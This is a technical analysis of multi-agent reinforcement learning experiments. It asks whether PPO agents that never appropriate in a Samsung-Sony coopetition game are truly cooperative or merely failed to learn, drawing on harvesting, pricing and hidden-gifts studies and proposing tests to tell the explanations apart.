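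None of the ten or so algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested achieved the shared reward even as often as agents acting at random. They then let each agent observe its own previous action, so that an agent whose network remembers earlier observations could connect the shared reward to having dropped the key. Independent agents trained with a plain actor-critic policy gradient now succeeded much more often than random agents, although their success varied a lot. The PPO-based methods still failed, as did QMIX, an off-policy method that learns a team value.

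The plain policy-gradient method and PPO are both on-policy, so discarding old data can't explain the difference between them. Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's clipping may be a problem when another agent's learning changes the rewards, though they didn't isolate its effect. The problem seems to come more from PPO or its settings than from on-policy learning in general, as in Coopetition-Gym's one-dimensional games, where REINFORCE earned more than IPPO.

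However, Malenfant and Richards describe the hidden-gifts task as fully cooperative, because an agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key. The task is therefore not a social dilemma. It shows that PPO can miss a delayed shared reward, but it does not show that PPO avoids exploiting others.

### How unusual is IPPO's zero?

No independent replication of IPPO's zero appropriation appears to exist; a search finds only Pant and Yu's own paper. Agents in other games also fail to find better options, but those games offer no similar case of PPO giving up a kind of exploitation that brings immediate reward.

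Exploitation is easy to learn in the harvesting and pricing games because taking an apple or a rival's customers brings an immediate reward, while the damage comes later or falls on others. Under the printed formula, appropriation in the Samsung-Sony game is also rewarded immediately, so PPO should learn it easily there too. If IPPO were generally bad at discovering exploitation, it should also have left more apples unharvested.

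PPO agents chose from a short list of actions in the harvesting games and in Deng and colleagues' markets, so they could not start with almost all of their actions at the bottom of a continuous range, as they may have done in the Samsung-Sony game. A pricing experiment could test whether this difference matters by running PPO in the same market twice, once with 15 prices and once with an unscaled continuous range.

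| Game | Learner | Direction of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung-Sony, most settings | IPPO | Takes nothing, which is too little under the printed formula | Unknown; possibly action scaling, early commitment or an unreported penalty |
| Samsung-Sony, η = 0.40 and β = 0.30 | ISAC | Takes some, but less than the formula favours | Unknown; possibly an unreported penalty |
| Gathering | Independent DQN | Takes more as apples become scarce | Knocking out a rival pays more |
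| Harvest | IPPO with individual rewards | Takes too much | Over-harvesting is a good response to others who over-harvest |
| Harvest | Independent DQN | Takes too much, then less | Longer training or replay; evidence from one run |
| Clean Up | IPPO with individual rewards | Nobody cleans | One agent gains nothing by cleaning alone |
| Pricing | PPO | Often undercuts, but colludes in some studies | Undercutting pays immediately; market and implementation also matter |
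| Pricing | Tabular Q-learning | Undercuts too little | Agents stop trying lower prices and keep inaccurate estimates |
| Pricing | SAC | Often holds back; no large missed gain in one-round tests | Learned punishment in 36% of simulations |
| Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid | DQN with one shared network | Defects more after more exploration | The network confuses cooperative and defecting behaviour |
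| Prisoner's Dilemma with a changing environment | Independent actor-critic | Can get stuck defecting with too little exploration | Preferences for defection grow too strong |
| Stag Hunt | IPPO | Misses the joint hunt in three of eight versions | Early joint hunts probably rarely succeed |
| Hidden gifts | PPO-based methods | Fail to share the key | Delayed shared reward; possibly clipping |

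## Does an agent that never exploits have a cooperative disposition?

Not necessarily. A program that always outputs *p* = 0 never exploits anyone, but it would do the same whatever taking earned and whoever its partner was. An agent with a cooperative disposition would hold back even though it could take and had learned that taking pays. IPPO's zero has three simpler explanations:

- The agents tried taking and learned that restraint earns more.
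- The agents never learned that taking earns more.
- There was nothing to take, because the joint value was close to zero.

### One training curve, three explanations

Suppose the firms' average *p* starts at 0.32, as it would for untrained agents with clipped bell curves, and falls to zero during training. Under the printed formula, any of these situations could lie behind the same curve:

| Explanation | Setting | Joint value at the end | Samsung's gain from raising *p* to 1 | Samsung's reward per round |
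|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint pays | η = 0.20, β = 0.90 | about 34 | −6 | about 254 |
| Never learned that taking pays | η = 0.50, β = 0.30 | about 34 | +13 | about 254 |
| Nothing to take | η = 0.50, β = 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 164 |

Samsung's reward is the same in the first two rows because η and β affect rewards only when somebody appropriates. A graph of returns would therefore show that the firms had stopped investing, but not whether agents at zero were playing well or missing 13 units a round.

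The explanations can also apply in sequence. If *p* drifts to zero while the firms invest almost nothing, investment may recover only after the agents have stopped trying to appropriate. The agents then have plenty to appropriate, but they have never learned that appropriating increases their reward.

### Agents that were too unskilled to over-harvest

Independent learners showed all three kinds of restraint in an early experiment. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained DQN agents to collect apples in a shared grid world. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of regrowing an apple if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remained, and no chance if none did. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

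Individual returns say little about how a group treats a shared resource, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward that all the agents collect per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If two agents earn 7 and 3, equality is 0.8. If they earn the same, it is 1.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, steady harvesting gives about 500, while steady harvesting that exhausts the apples by step 500 gives about 250.
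- Peace is the average number of agents that are not serving a time-out.

In the first of three phases, which lasted until about episode 900, apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents started by moving at random and were too poor at harvesting to exhaust the supply. They also quickly stopped firing their beams, which brought no benefit while there were enough apples for everyone.

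As the agents got better at finding apples, they began to strip the map of them. At the worst point, the apples were gone about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when acting at random.

From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to knock each other out with a beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples could regrow. Efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, final sustainability was considerably lower.

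| When training stops | What a researcher would see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 800 | Plentiful apples and few attacks | The agents harvest poorly and have no use for the beam |
| Episode 1,500 | Apples running out early | The agents harvest well, and nothing limits them |
| Episode 3,900 | Plentiful apples and many attacks | Time-outs limit the number of harvesters |

Agents showed restraint at episode 800 because they lacked skill. During the second phase, they also took nothing late in each episode, but only because no apples were left. An agent trained alone on a small map did learn the benefit of restraint, and harvested efficiently and sustainably, because no other agent could take the apples it left for later.

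Low exploitation at one point in training is therefore weak evidence about what the agents will do later. Pant and Yu's *p*\* has this weakness because it averages only the last 10% of training. If Perolat and colleagues' training had ended after 900 episodes, the same kind of average would have covered episodes 811 to 900, just before the collapse.

The agents correctly learned to stop firing their beams while apples were plentiful, but that lesson became outdated as everyone's skills improved and the incentives changed. After 3,000 episodes, agents that used the beam earned more than those that didn't, regardless of how many others used it.

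The parallel with IPPO is limited because collecting apples takes skill, whereas an agent in the Samsung-Sony game can appropriate by outputting a single number. If IPPO's agents were naive, they lacked evidence about appropriation rather than the ability to do it.

In Perolat and colleagues' last phase, the agents preserved the apples by attacking each other, which also shows why one measure of exploitation isn't enough. In the Samsung-Sony game, an agent with *p* = 0 can still harm its partner by investing too little. If Samsung cut its investment from 34 units to 5 while Sony invested 35, Sony's share of the joint value would fall from about 16 units to 6, even though Samsung appropriated nothing.

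### Do PPO agents respond to their partners' payoffs?

If IPPO's agents held back because their rewards included their partners' losses, removing those losses from the reward should change their behaviour. Pant and Yu have some evidence on this from their one-dimensional games. They trained each algorithm with partners' payoffs in its reward (the "integrated" reward) and without them (the "private" reward), and calculated the contribution of those payoffs as

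(R_integrated − R_private) / R_integrated

where R is the average return under each reward. An algorithm that earned 100 with the integrated reward and 60 with the private one would have a contribution of 40%.

The medians for IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C and self-play PPO were all below 20%, and Pant and Yu conclude from this that the four had learned policies "largely insensitive" to whether partners' payoffs counted. If so, IPPO's restraint is unlikely to come from concern for a partner's payoff.

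But the measure compares returns rather than behaviour, and the private and integrated rewards are calculated differently. Suppose Samsung and Sony each behave the same way under both rewards, and each receives a payoff of 100. Their private rewards total 200, while their integrated rewards are 164 and 186, which total 350. The contribution is then 43%, even though neither firm has changed its behaviour.

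For *n* agents with equal payoffs and the same weight D on each partner, unchanged behaviour gives a contribution of

(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D)

When D = 1, this equals 1 − 1/*n*. Pant and Yu report that the contribution in their collective-action games grows with the number of agents approximately as 1 − 1/*n*, as we would expect if much of it came from adding up more payoffs.

The meaning of the contribution figure therefore depends on how the main study recorded returns. Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* sums the rewards that the agents receive, so its integrated returns would include the partner terms. If the main study did the same, a contribution below 20% would mean, with the Samsung-Sony weights, that the firms' own payoffs were at least 29% lower when they trained on the integrated reward. The PPO agents' behaviour would then have changed in response to the reward, but for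 the worse.

In the games with trust, loyalty or reciprocity, the integrated reward also adds a term for those mechanisms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partners' payoffs. Insensitivity to the reward could also mean that the agent learned almost nothing, a real possibility for IPPO given its poor returns in these games.

Pant and Yu could estimate the purely arithmetic part by running their random policy under both rewards, since its actions don't depend on the reward. Comparing the agents' investments directly would be better.

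In the two-dimensional game, η = 0.30 and β = 0.90 is a good setting for comparing *p* under the two rewards. Under the printed formula, restraint is best for both firms with the integrated reward, and taking is best for both with the private reward. Agents that had learned from their payoffs should therefore switch from restraint to taking when the reward changes from integrated to private. If *p* is zero under both rewards, the agents either missed the gain from taking or had nothing to take.

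Even agents that switched would not have shown goodwill toward their partners. Coopetition-Gym's documentation calls the weight on a partner's payoff "instrumental concern" and distinguishes it from altruism, because the weight represents how much one firm's success depends on the other's. An agent that holds back because of this weight is still maximising its own reward.

### What the exploitation audit measures

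Pant and Yu also ran a "behavioral audit", which replaces the agents' choices with fixed actions. It therefore measures the games and can't show how trained policies respond to unusual situations, which is the purpose they give for it.

In one part of the audit, every agent invests the same share of its endowment, at 21 levels from 0% to 100%. At four of those levels, one agent then halves its investment while the others don't change theirs. This counts as exploitation if that agent gains and the others lose. Pant and Yu ran this part 1,056 times, covering 18 policies, and got the same classifications in each game whichever policy they were nominally testing. They correctly conclude that the results describe the game's structure.

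The other part tests changes over time, starting from agents that all invest half their endowments. It includes the 504 tests of abrupt investment cuts, and none of those cuts was profitable. Cutting investment gradually over the last 20% of the episode counted as exploitation in six of the 20 games, but the gain was at most 0.41% of the baseline return.

These results help determine whether a certain kind of exploitation would benefit an agent. They don't support Pant and Yu's later statement that "trained policies do not exploit temporal switchpoints", because no trained policy chose when to switch. The audit also changes only investment, so it gives no evidence about appropriation.

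To learn about an agent's disposition, a researcher has to change its circumstances and let it choose its own actions. The Melting Pot contest, a 2023 competition for agents in mixed-motive games, is a partial precedent for this kind of test. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the entrants' returns with those of the background agents they played with. In the Samsung-Sony game, the same comparison would show whether an agent did well at its partner's expense.

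### Tests that could separate the explanations

Four useful tests would change a trained IPPO agent's circumstances. Unless stated otherwise, the partner's policy should stay fixed so that the partner's learning doesn't confound the result.

The researchers reset Samsung's policy to appropriate heavily, with *p* averaging about 0.9, leave its investment policy unchanged, and resume PPO training. This gives the agent plenty of experience with heavy appropriation, as a high starting value of *p* in a hyperparameter sweep would, but here the agent has already collapsed. If there is nothing to take, *p* should drift with little effect on the return.

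The researchers repeat the reset with larger values of η, which raise the gain from taking. Without the reset, the agents couldn't discover that taking had become more profitable, because their rewards are the same for every η while both keep *p* at zero.

This test could also measure a penalty that the printed formula leaves out. Under the formula, at β = 0.30, taking becomes worthwhile for Samsung once η exceeds about 0.13. If Samsung kept returning to zero until η reached 0.80, the omitted penalty for full appropriation would seem to be about 0.67 times the joint value, or 23 units a round.

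This test pairs Samsung with a generous partner, a scripted Sony that invests 50 units every round, never appropriates and never reacts to what Samsung does. Samsung's investment also has to be fixed high enough, such as at 34 units, that there is something to take. The joint value is then about 41 units. With learning switched on, an agent that still varies *p* should start appropriating if it previously had nothing to take or held back only because its old partner punished taking. An agent that has stopped trying appropriation should stay at zero.

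One test is to switch Samsung from PPO to SAC and continue training, starting with some random actions that include high values of *p*. If *p* and the return both rise, PPO had missed a better option. If *p* settles near the minimum that SAC's entropy target allows, restraint probably gives a higher return than exploiting. A control group should continue with PPO for the same number of rounds, because Perolat and colleagues' agents changed their behaviour dramatically with more training under the same algorithm.

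| Test | Restraint pays | Never learned that taking pays | Nothing to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with *p* near 0.9 | *p* falls and return rises | *p* stays high and return is higher than at zero | *p* wanders and return barely changes |
| Repeat with higher η | *p* stays high only above some value of η | *p* stays high throughout | *p* still wanders |
| Generous partner, investment fixed | *p* stays at zero, unless fear of punishment was the reason | *p* stays at zero | *p* rises if the agent still varies it |
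| Continue with SAC | *p* stays near SAC's minimum | *p* and return rise | Investment rises first, then *p* |

The generous partner can also be used with learning switched off, to test how Samsung's existing policy treats a partner it could exploit without retaliation. Zero appropriation would still be ambiguous, because a policy that always outputs zero would behave the same way.

An agent would show better evidence of a cooperative disposition if it took from partners who took from it but left the generous partner alone, even after experiencing the higher reward from taking. Neither PPO nor SAC is designed to produce such an agent, because both train agents to maximise reward. If taking from a generous partner earns more reward, successful training should teach them to take.
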